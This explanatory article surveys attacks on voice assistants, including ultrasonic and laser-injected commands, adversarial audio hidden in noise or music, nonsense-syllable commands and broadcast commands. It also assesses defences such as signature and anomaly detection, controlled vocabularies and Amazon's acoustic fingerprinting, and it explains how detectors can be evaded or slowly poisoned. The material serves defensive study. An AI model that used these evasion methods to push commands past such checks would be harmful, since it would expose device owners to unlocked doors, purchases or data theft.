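# Sanity checks and anomaly detection against malicious voice-assistant commands

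## How does a spoken command become an action, and how can it be an attack?

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests. Apple released the first commercial one, Siri, in 2011; Amazon's Alexa followed in 2014 and Google Assistant in 2016. People use these assistants on phones and smart speakers to search the web, send messages, keep a diary and control home devices.

Anyone who can make a sound near the microphone can address a voice assistant. The sound can also come from a television or a web page that plays an audio file. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, Bispham (2020) traced the problem to two sources. First, sound is much harder to block than physical or network access, which locks and firewalls can restrict. Second, designers build assistants to respond flexibly to whatever people say, although computer systems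 should ordinarily distrust their input.

Some defences inspect the sound or the words of a command before the assistant acts on it. A sanity check, for example, tests whether the command is plausibly a genuine request. How an assistant processes speech determines where these defences can be placed, and the command "unlock the front door" illustrates the steps.

### From sound to action

Suppose someone says the wake word, the phrase that activates the assistant, and then "unlock the front door". The sound moves a diaphragm in the microphone, which converts the movement into an electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a converter turns it into numbers. While the device waits for the wake word, it keeps only a short stretch of audio, which it constantly overwrites, and checks only whether that audio contains the wake word. This is a much smaller task than transcribing speech,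 so the device can do it alone, but it still makes errors. Bispham's thesis mentions cases in which "a Lexus" activated Alexa and "cocaine noodles" was mistaken for "OK Google".

Once the wake word has occurred, the assistants of 2020 streamed the audio that followed to the provider's servers for speech recognition. The recogniser cuts the audio into short overlapping frames and computes for each frame a set of numbers that describe its spectrum, the acoustic features. In the classical design it then searches for the word sequence W that best accounts for the features X:

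W* = arg max P(X | W) · P(W)

The first factor comes from an acoustic model and gives the likelihood that these words would produce these sounds. The second comes from a language model and gives the probability of the words occurring in that order. "Unlock the front door" and "unlock the frond door" sound almost alike, but the language model gives the first a higher probability. This normally corrects errors, but it can also help an attack. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2018) pointed out that once the recogniser has matched one meaningless sound to a word of the attacker's command, the language model raises the probability of the words that usually follow it. Newer end-to-end recognisers, described in the survey *Sok* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), combine both models in one network that goes straight from features to words, and they also produce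 a transcript.

The next stage, natural language understanding, infers an intent from the transcript, which is the action apparently being requested. The result is often stored as a semantic frame, which has a domain (smart home), an intent (unlock) and slots for details (front door). "Unlock the front door" and "Open up the front door for me" should produce the same frame, so the mapping has to tolerate different wordings. The mapping is usually statistical, and most systems reject a request only if the best match falls below a confidence threshold.

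Dialogue management then selects the response. One component tracks the state of the conversation, such as whether the assistant has just asked "which door?", and a policy maps that state to an action. In 2020 the policies were still mostly hand-written rules. Finally, the assistant sends the instruction to the lock and perhaps synthesises a spoken confirmation.

No step in this chain tests whether the request is plausible. A well-formed frame with a high enough score leads to an open door. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, in *Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface* (2019), found no scope for further defences at the dialogue-management stage of the assistants then on sale, because that stage depended entirely on what the earlier ones passed to it. They nevertheless suggested it as a place to build new ones. It is easy to see why, since each stage adds something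 that a filter could examine:

| Stage | What the command has become | What a check could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Capture and wake word | A waveform | Frequencies, distortions, a match with a stored recording |
| Speech recognition | The transcript "unlock the front door" | The wording, the confidence score, agreement with a second recogniser |
| Language understanding | Intent: unlock; slot: front door | Whether the intent fits the transcript and the user's habits |
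| Dialogue management | The intent plus the conversation and account history | The hour, earlier requests, the state of other devices in the home |
| Provider's servers | One request among those from many homes | Whether the same sound or request has reached many devices at once |

### What a person nearby would perceive

Bispham and her co-authors classify malicious commands by how people perceive them, because they expect the technical weaknesses to change from one generation of assistants to the next while the categories of human hearing stay the same. They mainly distinguish overt commands, which any listener would understand as speech, from covert commands, which people nearby either do not hear or do not hear as that command. They divide covert commands into five groups: silence, noise, music, nonsense and "missense", their word for speech with an unrelated meaning.

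An attacker who uses plain speech needs no technical skill. In 2017 a Burger King television advertisement contained a spoken command that activated Google Home speakers in viewers' homes. In another case a person outside a house opened its door by shouting to Siri. An overt attack depends on the owner being absent or asleep, although distraction may be enough. Bispham cites a listening experiment by Dalton and Fraenkel in which people following one conversation failed to notice the word "gorilla" repeated out of context in another conversation in the same room.

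Silent attacks exploit the microphone. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, trace the most common kind to the microphone's amplifier. The attacker takes a recorded command m(t), uses it to modulate a tone that people cannot hear, typically between 16 and 40 kilohertz, and plays

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos ωt

A perfect amplifier would only enlarge s(t), producing nothing at speech frequencies, but real amplifiers also add a small amount of s(t)². Since cos² ωt equals ½(1 + cos 2ωt), the squared term contains ½(1 + m(t))², which expands to ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)². The command m(t) therefore appears at speech frequencies inside the electronics, though nobody in the room heard it. A modulated laser beam aimed at the microphone from more than 100 metres away can also inject a command. *SUAD* (2025) explores sending inaudible ultrasound through solid material instead of air.

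An early attack that disguised commands as noise targeted Google Now, the predecessor of Google Assistant. Vaidya and colleagues extracted the acoustic features of a spoken command and rebuilt a sound from those features alone. The recogniser still identified the command, while people heard a mangled noise. Carlini and colleagues extended the work in 2016 and confirmed with recruited listeners that the commands were unintelligible. Attackers can also hide commands in music. CommanderSong, an attack by Yuan and colleagues, makes small computed changes to a song so that a speech recogniser transcribes a command from it. Both kinds of attack use adversarial audio, which is sound that an attacker has altered by computation so that a recogniser produces the transcript the attacker wants.

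Nonsense attacks work because a speech recogniser tends to fit every syllable to a real word. When Bispham and colleagues said "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times in 2018, it transcribed the phrase as "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". An attacker looks for syllables whose nearest real words form a command.

A missense attack uses speech whose meaning is unrelated to the command it triggers. In one variety, the speech is transcribed incorrectly. Iter and colleagues, for example, altered a recording of "Please call Stella" so that a recogniser transcribed it as "Siri call police". In a second variety, the transcript is correct but the assistant misinterprets the intent. Siri made this kind of error without being attacked when it interpreted the bank of a river as a financial institution.

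Bispham claims that these groups cover every attack by sound and never overlap. That is true for any one listener, but one person may hear noise where another hears garbled speech. The scheme is more useful for showing which checks can work against which attacks. A shout through the window, an ultrasonic signal and a doctored song can all produce the same transcript, "unlock the front door", so a check on the wording or the intent can treat them alike. But that check can't detect anything odd about the sound, because the transcript doesn't record it. A test for distorted audio can detect some odd sounds, but it misses a clear voice from a television, which contains no distortion. When an attack targets language understanding, both the audio and the transcript are ordinary, and the discrepancy is between the transcript and the intent.

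### What an attacker can gain, and needs to know

Bispham and colleagues distinguish three things an attacker can gain: extracting data, entering data and causing a physical action. Diao and colleagues gave an example of data extraction in 2014. A malicious phone app plays commands through the phone's loudspeaker while the owner sleeps. The assistant dials a number that connects to a recorder, then reads the owner's calendar aloud into the call. Entering data could mean posting to social media in the victim's name. One physical action is unlocking a door, which Xu and colleagues list among the harms that designers of voice-controlled systems should expect. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds bank transfers, purchases and fake messages asking friends for money.

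Researchers consider these threats plausible and have demonstrated some of them on test devices, but they are not drawn from reported cases. The incidents that reached the news were milder, such as the advertisement, or a Google Home and an Amazon Echo that triggered each other with their spoken answers in an endless loop. What a command can do depends on which accounts and devices the owner has connected and whether the service requires further confirmation.

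The number of homes an attack reaches depends on how the command is delivered. A broadcast reaches many homes at once, and so can malware. *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants* (He, Kundu and Ahamad, 2024) assumes that an attacker has infected computers near voice assistants. Each computer records its owner, assembles commands in the owner's voice and plays them aloud. Attackers could use internet-connected loudspeakers in a similar way, and by 2017 there were reports that outsiders had taken control of some.

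Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the inner workings of the recogniser and can compute which small change to the audio will alter the transcript. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. A black-box attacker can only submit input and observe the result, which Xu and colleagues regard as the typical situation with commercial assistants. Keeping the recogniser's workings secret offers limited protection. Papernot and colleagues showed with image classifiers that an attacker can collect a system's answers, train a substitute model on them and use the substitute to craft deceptive inputs. The number of queries may reveal the attack, so He and colleagues excluded methods that need many.

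An adaptive attacker knows which check is in place and designs the attack to pass it, but may know nothing about the recogniser. For example, someone who learns that a provider blocks a particular recording can make another one without understanding neural networks.

### Input checks, other defences and how to score them

Much of the work on protecting assistants examines the source of a sound rather than the request. Speaker recognition compares the voice with a stored profile of the user and accepts it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. He and colleagues tested this on Alexa with 20 profiles, joining short fragments of each speaker's unrelated recordings into commands. With 30 seconds of speech, half the commands succeeded even where the application required a high-confidence match, and with four minutes 80 per cent did. The experimenters enrolled the profiles with synthetic voices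 to avoid handling biometric data, so success rates could differ for profiles that people record themselves. Liveness detection tests whether the sound comes from a living person or a loudspeaker. One system, VocalPrint, uses millimetre-wave radar to detect throat vibrations. According to He and colleagues, assistants did not use liveness detection as of 2024. Changes at the microphone stop certain signals before they enter the device. MetaGuardian, designed by Ning and colleagues, is a small 3D-printed part that fits over the microphone and filters out sound between 16 and 40 kilohertz.

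An ultrasound filter doesn't block a command in ordinary speech from a television, and speaker recognition may accept a good imitation of the owner's voice. An input check examines the content of the input, regardless of its source. It can use signature-based detection, which compares the input with stored patterns of known attacks, or anomaly-based detection, which flags departures from a model of normal use.

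Two numbers measure how well any such check performs. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine commands it wrongly flags. Suppose a check gives every command a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold, and a test contains 100 attacks and 1,000 genuine commands. At a low threshold, the check flags 98 attacks and 50 genuine commands, so its detection rate is 98 per cent and its false-positive rate is 5 per cent. At a high threshold, it flags 90 attacks and 10 genuine commands, and the rates fall to 90 and 1 per cent. At a threshold between these, it flags 96 attacks and 40 genuine commands, so it misses 4 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the genuine commands. This shared figure is the equal error rate. Two checks can be compared by this one number, but a provider can run a check at a different threshold.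 Genuine commands vastly outnumber attacks in daily use, so most providers would accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms.

A detection rate alone is weak evidence that a check works, because a check that flags every command detects every attack. The rate also applies only to the attacks tested. Carlini and colleagues built a classifier that caught 99.8 per cent of their own mangled commands, but warned that attackers could respond with commands made to evade it.

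## How do the methods of malware defence carry over to voice commands?

Carlini and colleagues' classifier uses signature-based detection, a method borrowed from antivirus software. Anomaly-based detection came from computer network monitoring.

### Scanners and intrusion detectors

An antivirus scanner holds a database of signatures from known malicious programs. The simplest signature is a hash, a short number computed from all the bytes of a file. The scanner computes the hash of each new file and looks it up in the database. A match almost certainly means that the file is a copy of the known program. But changing a single byte changes the hash, so scanners also search for shorter byte sequences that a whole family of programs shares. When the scanner finds a match, it moves the file to quarantine, a protected folder where the file cannot run and the user can later delete or restore it.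 A program that nobody has analysed yet has no signature and may pass.

An anomaly-based intrusion detector records normal network traffic, builds a baseline from it and flags departures, so it needs no examples of attacks. Suppose a server receives an average of 200 connection requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 20. A detector with a threshold three standard deviations above the average flags any minute with more than 260 requests. This can catch a new attack, but it also flags the surge when a news story sends many genuine visitors to the server.

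Some detectors learn the baseline with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input x and then rebuilds it as x̂. After training on normal data, the network should rebuild normal input well and unfamiliar input badly, so the detector flags x if the reconstruction error, for example ‖x − x̂‖², exceeds a threshold. *Detecting In-vehicle Intrusion via Semi-supervised Learning-based Convolutional Adversarial Autoencoders* (2022) compared a detector of this type with a more elaborate one on attacks against a car's internal network. The study simulated an unknown attack by removing the labelled examples of one attack type from the training data. The elaborate detector still scored above 0.99 for every type on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. However, the study found a trade-off between detecting known and unknown attacks. The test was also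 easier than detecting an entirely new attack, because the study's definition of an unknown attack allowed unlabelled examples of it in the training data.

### What corresponds to the file and the signature

A voice assistant's defences check a single command instead of a file. They can examine it as audio, as a transcript or as an intent.

| Part | In malware and network defence | In a voice assistant | What is different |
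|---|---|---|---|
| Object inspected | A file or network message | The audio, transcript or intent of one command | The same words never produce exactly the same audio twice |
| Signature | A hash or byte sequence | Acoustic features typical of an attack, a stored recording or a known wording | Rooms and microphones alter the sound |
| Baseline | Usual network traffic | Usual audio from this type of microphone, or the household's usual requests | One home supplies few commands to learn from |
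| Quarantine | A protected folder | The assistant holds the command and asks the user | The user is waiting for an answer |

Signatures are the hardest part of malware defence to carry over. Copies of a malicious file have the same bytes on every computer, but a broadcast command sounds different in each home because of echoes and background noise. A hash of the audio would also differ, so a voice signature has to match approximately. Acoustic fingerprints do this for copies of one recording. A classifier can cover a whole type of attack by learning a boundary between examples of attacks and genuine commands, which then serves as the signature.

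The boundary may be valid for only one type of device. A patent, *Method of defending against inaudible attacks on voice assistant* (2022), describes a trained detector for ultrasonic commands that requires normal and malicious samples from each type of device. Zhang, Yan and colleagues tested ultrasonic commands on 16 devices in *DolphinAttack* (2017), and their results show why this may be necessary. An iPhone 4s accepted commands on carrier tones from 20 to 42 kilohertz, while an iPhone 5s accepted them at only a few single frequencies. The paper attributes such differences to the microphones and audio circuits.

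Voice providers have one advantage over antivirus companies. If the assistant sends its audio to the provider's servers, the provider can add a signature there and protect every customer at once. An anomaly detector could supply new signatures. *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2021) proposed detecting recordings with types of attack missing from the training set, so that analysts could add those attacks to their database.

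Quarantine is more awkward. A file can wait in a folder for days, but "turn off the oven" can't.

### Bispham's model and ratings

Bispham and colleagues placed the available defences in the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model John Boyd developed for military use. Each side in a conflict observes its surroundings, works out what they mean, decides what to do and acts, then starts again. One side can disrupt the other's decisions by presenting it with ambiguous, deceptive or novel situations. In this model, a voice assistant observes by capturing sound, orients through speech recognition and language understanding, decides through dialogue management, and acts by giving a spoken reply or operating a device.

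Bispham preferred this model to the cyber kill chain, which describes an attack as a linear series of stages. Conversation is cyclical, and an assistant's reply can become the next input to the same device or another, as happened when the Google Home and the Amazon Echo kept triggering each other.

The model places each attack at the stage where the attacker gains control. Overt and silent commands exploit the observe stage, while commands disguised as noise, music, nonsense or missense exploit the orient stage. Defences fall into two groups. Preventive defences stop malicious input from entering at the observe stage. Reactive defences detect malicious input at the orient stage and trigger a response. In her thesis, Bispham judged which attacks each defence might counter and how effective it was:

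| Defence | Stage | Plain speech | Inaudible sound | Noise, music, nonsense, missense | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User presence | Observe | Yes | No | No | Strong |
| Access control (rules for which sound sources may reach the assistant) | Observe | Yes | No | No | Weak |
| Changes to audio capture | Observe | No | Yes | No | Strong |
| Speaker recognition | Observe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
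| Liveness detection | Observe | No | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Confidence thresholds | Orient | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| Input validation | Orient | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| Signature-based detection | Orient | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| Anomaly-based detection | Orient | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| Adversarial training (adding deceptive examples to the training data) | Orient | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| Input transformation (compressing audio to destroy hidden changes) | Orient | No | No | Yes | Weak |

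These ratings are judgements from the literature and aren't based on a numerical standard. User presence, for instance, is "strong" only while someone is in the room and paying attention. Bispham accepts that an attack may already be under way when the user notices it, and she repeats the advice to unplug the device before leaving home.

Two of the table's entries for reactive defences are questionable. The table lists no role for signature-based detection against inaudible sound, yet Zhang and colleagues built a classifier to detect it, which Bispham discusses under signature-based defences. The table also lists no role for anomaly-based detection against plain speech. That is correct for a check that looks for odd sounds, but a check for unusual requests could flag a clearly spoken request to unlock the door at three in the morning.

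The "weak" ratings for signature-based and anomaly-based detection rest on separate arguments, one about the number of possible inputs and one about measuring distance.

### Can a detector learn what attacks sound like?

Bispham argues that attackers have an advantage over a classifier that learns from examples, because they can produce more kinds of sound than any training set could represent and need only one that the classifier gets wrong. The early classifiers provide some evidence on this.

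In 2016, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, in *Hidden Voice Commands*, used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature in a list x by a learned weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(attack | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Their software measured features of each short frame of a recording, such as its energy, how often the waveform crossed zero, the centre of the spectrum and how much the spectrum had changed since the previous frame. The classifier received the averages and standard deviations of these measurements. The genuine speech came from a collection in which 30 Americans spoke the same 50 sentences and another 109 spoke 185 sentences each. They produced the attacks with their mangling procedure. They added noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall to both the attacks and the genuine speech. They trained the classifier on nine tenths of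 the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, ten times in rotation. The detection rate of 99.8 per cent comes from this test, in which the classifier wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of the genuine speech.

All the attacks in that test came from the same procedure as the attacks in the training data. The experimenters also tested the classifier on 51 commands from their white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. None of these were in the training data, and the classifier detected only 69.3 per cent of them. It generalised far better to new speakers, wrongly flagging 0.8 per cent of 569 recordings of people with different accents.

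Zhang and colleagues noticed that an ultrasonic command, once the microphone has turned it back into speech, differs from an ordinary recording between 500 and 1,000 hertz. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, on 15 features of the audio. They recorded 12 synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri", each once as ordinary sound and once through the ultrasonic attack. After training on ten of the 24 samples, the classifier correctly identified the other 14, which were seven attacks and seven ordinary recordings.

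Seven attacks are too few to establish a detection rate, because a classifier that catches only two attacks in three would still catch all seven about 6 per cent of the time. The test also used a single phrase and no human voices. It was adequate as a check of feasibility, which is how Zhang and colleagues presented it.

Roy and colleagues achieved a stronger result for ultrasound. According to a survey, *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), their detector reached 99 per cent accuracy by looking for traces below 50 hertz that human speech does not leave. The term ½m(t)² in the amplifier's output can explain these traces because squaring a voice signal creates new components at the differences between its frequencies, some of which are very low.

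Carlini and colleagues expected an arms race in which attackers would probably keep the advantage as long as people and machines process speech differently. Evading their classifier would still take some work, because the mangling that hides a command strongly affects the features the classifier uses. An attacker would need a way to hide commands that keeps many characteristics of normal speech. Later tests by adaptive attackers examine how hard that is.

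Later surveys support Bispham's argument. *SoK: A Study of the Security on Voice Processing Systems* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) observed that researchers usually build defences from known attacks, so the attacker always moves first. It also found little evidence of how easily the defences could run on commercial systems, since researchers often tested them on systems of their own. In 2023, *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* listed unseen attacks as a weakness of such classifiers, and noted that an attacker can also deceive the classifier if it is a neural network. The survey mentions one adversarial audio detector that performed better on white-box attacks than on black-box ones. Carlini and colleagues had found the opposite, so the attacker's knowledge of the recogniser does not by itself predict which attacks a classifier will miss.

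A detector can also find attacks by learning only what normal audio sounds like. *Learning Normality is Enough* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presented one such detector, NormDetect, which flags ultrasonic commands by their larger reconstruction error. On 383,320 test samples from 24 devices, it had an average equal error rate of 2.23 per cent and an average AUC of 99.48 per cent. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine command. *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended detection to commands injected with lasers or electromagnetic signals and reported an average AUC of 98 per cent.

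These results are good evidence against Bispham's argument when it is applied to attacks that exploit the hardware. An attacker can choose any words for an ultrasonic command, but the microphone's distortion still leaves a trace in the signal. Nonsense syllables spoken aloud leave no such trace, so the argument still holds for them. Error rates also matter more in daily use than in a test. At NormDetect's equal error rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have about three genuine ones flagged each week, unless the provider raised the threshold.

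### Can it measure how unusual a command is?

An anomaly detector needs a measure of how far an input is from normal. A network detector can count connection requests, but Bispham and colleagues doubt that speech offers anything so easy to measure. They argue that no phonetic or semantic measure reliably separates the sounds and meanings that people perceive as different.

A common phonetic measure counts how many phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one phrase into another. In "unlock the front door", replacing the last sound of "front" with a "d" counts as one edit, and hardly anyone would notice it before the word "door". Replacing the first sound of "door" with an "f" also counts as one edit, but it produces "unlock the front four". Similarly, many semantic measures place "lock" and "unlock" close together because the words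 occur in similar contexts, although the commands have opposite effects.

Bispham and colleagues cite two studies in support. Kong and colleagues compared the errors of people and speech recognisers using a phonetic distance measure and found significant differences. Budanitsky and Hirst put wrong words into texts and tested whether several semantic measures could find them, but none matched human judgement. A detector based on such measures would miss some attacks and reject some genuine commands.

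A measure can still be useful without matching human perception, as long as it separates attacks from genuine commands. In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, Akinwande, Cintas and colleagues (2020) searched the neural network that processes the audio for groups of units whose activity was unusual compared with their activity on normal audio. Their method needs no labelled attacks and detected several kinds of adversarial audio in several datasets, though they acknowledged that an attacker who knew the method might be able to adapt to it. NormDetect's reconstruction error also doesn't rely on phonetic or semantic distance.

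Bispham's argument is strongest for nonsense and missense. These sounds can be physically normal, and the only anomaly is that a person would not understand them as the command. A check would need a good model of human understanding to detect that directly.

Checks on behaviour avoid most of the difficulty. They use times, counts and intents, which are as easy to measure as connection requests, and there are far fewer possibilities to learn. A household that uses 30 intents has only 720 combinations of intent and hour of the day. Suppose the assistant has recorded 400 requests to unlock the door, none of them between midnight and five in the morning. By a standard statistical rule, the true share of requests in those hours is at most 3 in 400, or 0.75 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A request to unlock the door at three in the morning is therefore unusual for this household.

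This kind of check also misses a malicious command that fits the household's habits, and it flags the owner who comes home unusually late. An attacker can also change what the check treats as normal. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) describes a technique called "Boiling Frog" against detectors that regularly retrain on recent data. The attacker slowly feeds in misleading data until the detector misses more attacks. In related work, an attacker who controlled 5 to 15 per cent of the traffic could defeat another type of network detector. In a home with 20 commands a day, 5 per cent is one command. An attacker could use a hijacked loudspeaker to ask for the time every night for several weeks, and a check based only on the time of day would come to treat night-time requests as normal. The percentages come from networks, so they give only a rough idea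 of the effort needed against a voice assistant.

Bispham's two arguments apply even less to checks for repetition. If the same sound reaches thousands of homes within a few seconds, the provider can notice without knowing what attacks sound like or how people would perceive them. The check has to recognise two recordings as copies of the same sound, which is much easier than judging what a listener would understand. But these checks don't help when an attacker targets one home.

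### Accepting only a fixed set of commands

Both detection methods try to pick out bad input and let everything else through. A stricter approach is to accept only approved input, just as some companies allow only approved programs to run on their computers. Websites validate input in the same way. A form that accepts only digits in the telephone field blocks an attacker who types database instructions into it.

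For speech, designers can use a controlled natural language, which restricts the vocabulary and grammar of ordinary language so that each permitted sentence has exactly one meaning that the computer can carry out. A smart lock might accept "unlock the front door" and reject "open up the front door for me". Designers have developed such languages for situations where misunderstandings are dangerous, such as giving orders to military robots.

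This is harder with speech than with text, because different words can sound the same. Bispham and colleagues cite Kaljurand and Alumäe, who studied controlled languages for smartphones and recommended avoiding words that are distinct in writing but not in speech. In Estonian, for example, a calculator may confuse the place name "Pii" with the number pi. Mubin and colleagues invented ROILA, a language for talking to robots in which the words sound clearly different from one another.

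A restricted vocabulary can block missense attacks that rely on ambiguous wording, because each permitted sentence has only one interpretation. It is less effective against attacks on speech recognition, because a recogniser with few words may still match a meaningless sound to the nearest permitted word. Bispham demonstrated such confusion with a controlled vocabulary in earlier work.

The confidence thresholds that assistants already use are a looser form of the same idea. In Bispham's experiments, Google Assistant said it did not understand some nonsense commands, but others succeeded, and some missense commands got past the equivalent feature in Alexa. Raising the threshold would stop more of these commands but also reject more genuine requests.

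If an assistant accepts only a fixed set of commands, people have to learn them. Providers want customers to speak naturally, so a controlled language for the whole assistant would remove much of what they are selling. A provider could instead require exact wording only for risky actions, such as unlocking a door or transferring money, so that users would have a handful of phrases to remember. An attacker can learn those phrases too, and the assistant would still accept an overt command in the correct words.

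## What does it show when the same command reaches many devices?

An overt command with the right words passes a check on wording, but the provider may notice that many homes have sent the same recording at the same moment. In April 2017, for example, an actor in a Burger King television advertisement asked Google Home what a Whopper burger was, and smart speakers around the United States responded by searching for the ingredients, as VentureBeat later recalled. Google soon blocked the advertisement, but news outlets then reported that altered versions had activated the speakers again.

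Burger King wanted publicity, and the worst result of its advertisement was an unwanted answer. In January 2019 the television host Stephen Colbert went further and told Alexa on air to buy 20 bundles of paper towels. A provider can prepare for an advertisement if it receives the recording in advance, but it has to detect a talk-show joke from the requests that arrive.

### How an acoustic fingerprint is made and matched

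To find copies, the provider must recognise the same sound recorded in thousands of rooms. Amazon does this with acoustic fingerprints, based on a method that Jaap Haitsma and Ton Kalker published in 2002. The Amazon patent *Methods and devices for ignoring similar audio being received by a system* (Rosen, Rodehorst and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps.

The software first cuts the audio into overlapping frames of about 380 milliseconds. A Fourier transform, which separates a sound into its frequencies, then gives the energy in each of 33 bands between about 300 and 2,000 hertz. Next, the software compares each pair of neighbouring bands in one frame with the same pair in the frame before. If E(n, m) is the logarithm of the energy in frame n and band m, the comparison can be written as

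d = [E(n, m) − E(n, m+1)] − [E(n−1, m) − E(n−1, m+1)]

The software stores a 1 if d is greater than zero and a 0 otherwise. Since 33 bands form 32 neighbouring pairs, each frame produces 32 bits. The fingerprint is the sequence of bits from all the frames, in order.

Suppose the lower band's log energy rises from 5.0 to 6.0 between one frame and the next, while the upper band's rises from 4.0 to 4.5. The gap between them grows from 1.0 to 1.5, so d is 0.5 and the software stores a 1. If a television's loudspeaker adds 2.0 to the lower band's log energy and 1.0 to the upper band's in both frames, the gaps become 2.0 and 2.5, and d is still 0.5. Any steady change to a band cancels out, whether from the volume setting, the loudspeaker or the microphone.

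Background noise and echoes are not steady, so they change some bits, mostly those for which d was already close to zero, because a small disturbance can then change its sign. To tolerate these errors, the software calculates the bit error rate, which is the fraction of bits that differ between two fingerprints. If the rate is below a threshold, it treats the recordings as copies of the same sound.

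Alex Rudnicky, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Popular Science (*An ‘acoustic fingerprint’ should keep Alexa from waking during Amazon’s Super Bowl*) that a new slice may begin every 10 milliseconds. At that spacing, one second of sound produces about 3,200 bits. Two unrelated recordings would differ in about half of those bits by chance. If noise changed 800 bits in a copy, its bit error rate would be 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected of unrelated sounds. A longer recording separates the two cases more clearly, which fits Amazon's remark that noisy audio can yield a match but needs more data.

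When many devices receive the same command, what that shows depends on the sound, not the words. Thousands of people may ask for the weather at seven in the morning, but each produces a different recording. Recordings of two genuine requests should therefore rarely match, although two customers who speak through the same synthetic voice might produce nearly identical audio.

### Amazon's matching of broadcasts

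Amazon applied for a patent on the basic idea in September 2014. Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe (2017), in *Audible command filtering*, proposed to store fingerprints of advertisements that contain the wake word and to cancel any command that matched one. They also proposed to compare commands that arrive from many devices at about the same time. Amazon described a working system in a blog post in 2019, which VentureBeat reported in detail. It checks a request in up to three ways:

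| Check | Compared with | If it matches |
|---|---|---|
| On most Echo devices | A small set of advertisements that Amazon expects to be on air | The device does not wake |
| In the cloud, against stored recordings | A larger database, using the audio after the wake word too | The device wakes briefly and turns off |
| In the cloud, against live requests | A fraction of the requests arriving at about the same time | Amazon examines the request more closely and may turn the device off |

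The device holds only a few fingerprints because its processor is slow. Only the live check can find an unexpected broadcast. When a request matches those of at least two other customers, Amazon treats it as a "media event" and keeps the fingerprint for a while so that it can also recognise later copies.

Rosen and colleagues explain in their patent that a match is suspicious because two separate devices are very unlikely to pick up the same audio within a few seconds by chance. A single match is enough for the server to stop speech recognition and instruct the device to go back to waiting for the wake word. The fingerprinting runs in parallel with speech recognition, so it need not delay a genuine request. The server might keep, for example, the last 100 fingerprints or those from the last two, five or ten seconds.

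Language Log's *Alexa disguises her name?* quotes a February 2018 post in which Amazon stated that "as many as 80 to 90 percent of devices" would not respond to an unexpected broadcast. Fortune (2018) reported the same figure. A year later, VentureBeat applied it to the stored and live checks together, which is a different claim, since stored fingerprints should make expected advertisements easier to stop. None of the three accounts describes a test that produced the figure.

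Independent evidence is limited. The Popular Science reporter played an Echo Dot the recording of Colbert's order, and the device woke briefly and then turned off. That is what should happen when the cloud has a stored fingerprint of the recording, but it was one trial on one device. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental activation, found records of "strong fingerprint match" for some commercials and located videos of those commercials. It also found false matches and questioned how robust the technique was.

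Even if the 80 to 90 per cent figure is right, whether it is good enough depends on what the command does. If an unexpected broadcast reached a million speakers and 80 per cent stayed silent, 200,000 would still respond. That is tolerable if the broadcast is a joke and the speakers only reply that they didn't understand, but it would be a serious failure if the command unlocked doors.

Amazon built the system to stop devices from waking by accident. Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe wanted to avoid interrupting people watching television and overwhelming Amazon's servers when millions of devices woke during a popular sporting event. Rosen and colleagues aimed to save computing resources and avoid confusing replies. Michael Rodehorst, an Amazon scientist and co-inventor on the second patent, did mention pranks in 2019, but an attacker has a reason to disguise the recording that a comedian doesn't have.

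The 2014 application also suggests that advertisers could add a signal that people can't hear, and that devices would ignore any command accompanied by it. This depends even more on cooperation, since an attacker would leave the signal out. A Reddit user reported that some Alexa advertisements contained unusually little sound between 3,000 and 6,000 hertz, and suspected that this was such a signal. Language Log examined all ten uses of "Alexa" in the 2018 Super Bowl advertisement and did not find that pattern.

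Amazon's *Audio Fingerprinting*, its current guidance for advertisers, requires them to submit a television recording for fingerprinting at least 12 business days before it airs. The three seconds before and after "Alexa" must contain distinguishable sound at a similar volume, so an advertisement can't open with the wake word. The guidance covers known recordings and doesn't mention live comparison between homes, so the 2019 description may no longer match what Amazon does.

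### How many copies are enough?

Amazon has not published the fraction of requests it compares, but an example with invented figures shows why the fraction matters. Suppose the provider puts a random 1 per cent of incoming requests into a shared pool, compares every request with the pool, and flags a recording when the pool contains at least two copies from other customers.

If an attack produces 500 copies at the same moment, the pool will contain five of them on average. The actual number varies by chance and approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events occur. With an average of λ copies in the pool, the probability of at least two is

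P = 1 − e^−λ (1 + λ)

The probability of detection is about 0.96 for 500 copies (λ = 5) and about 0.09 for 50 copies (λ = 0.5). An attack on 50 homes would therefore usually go undetected, while one on 5,000 would almost certainly be noticed.

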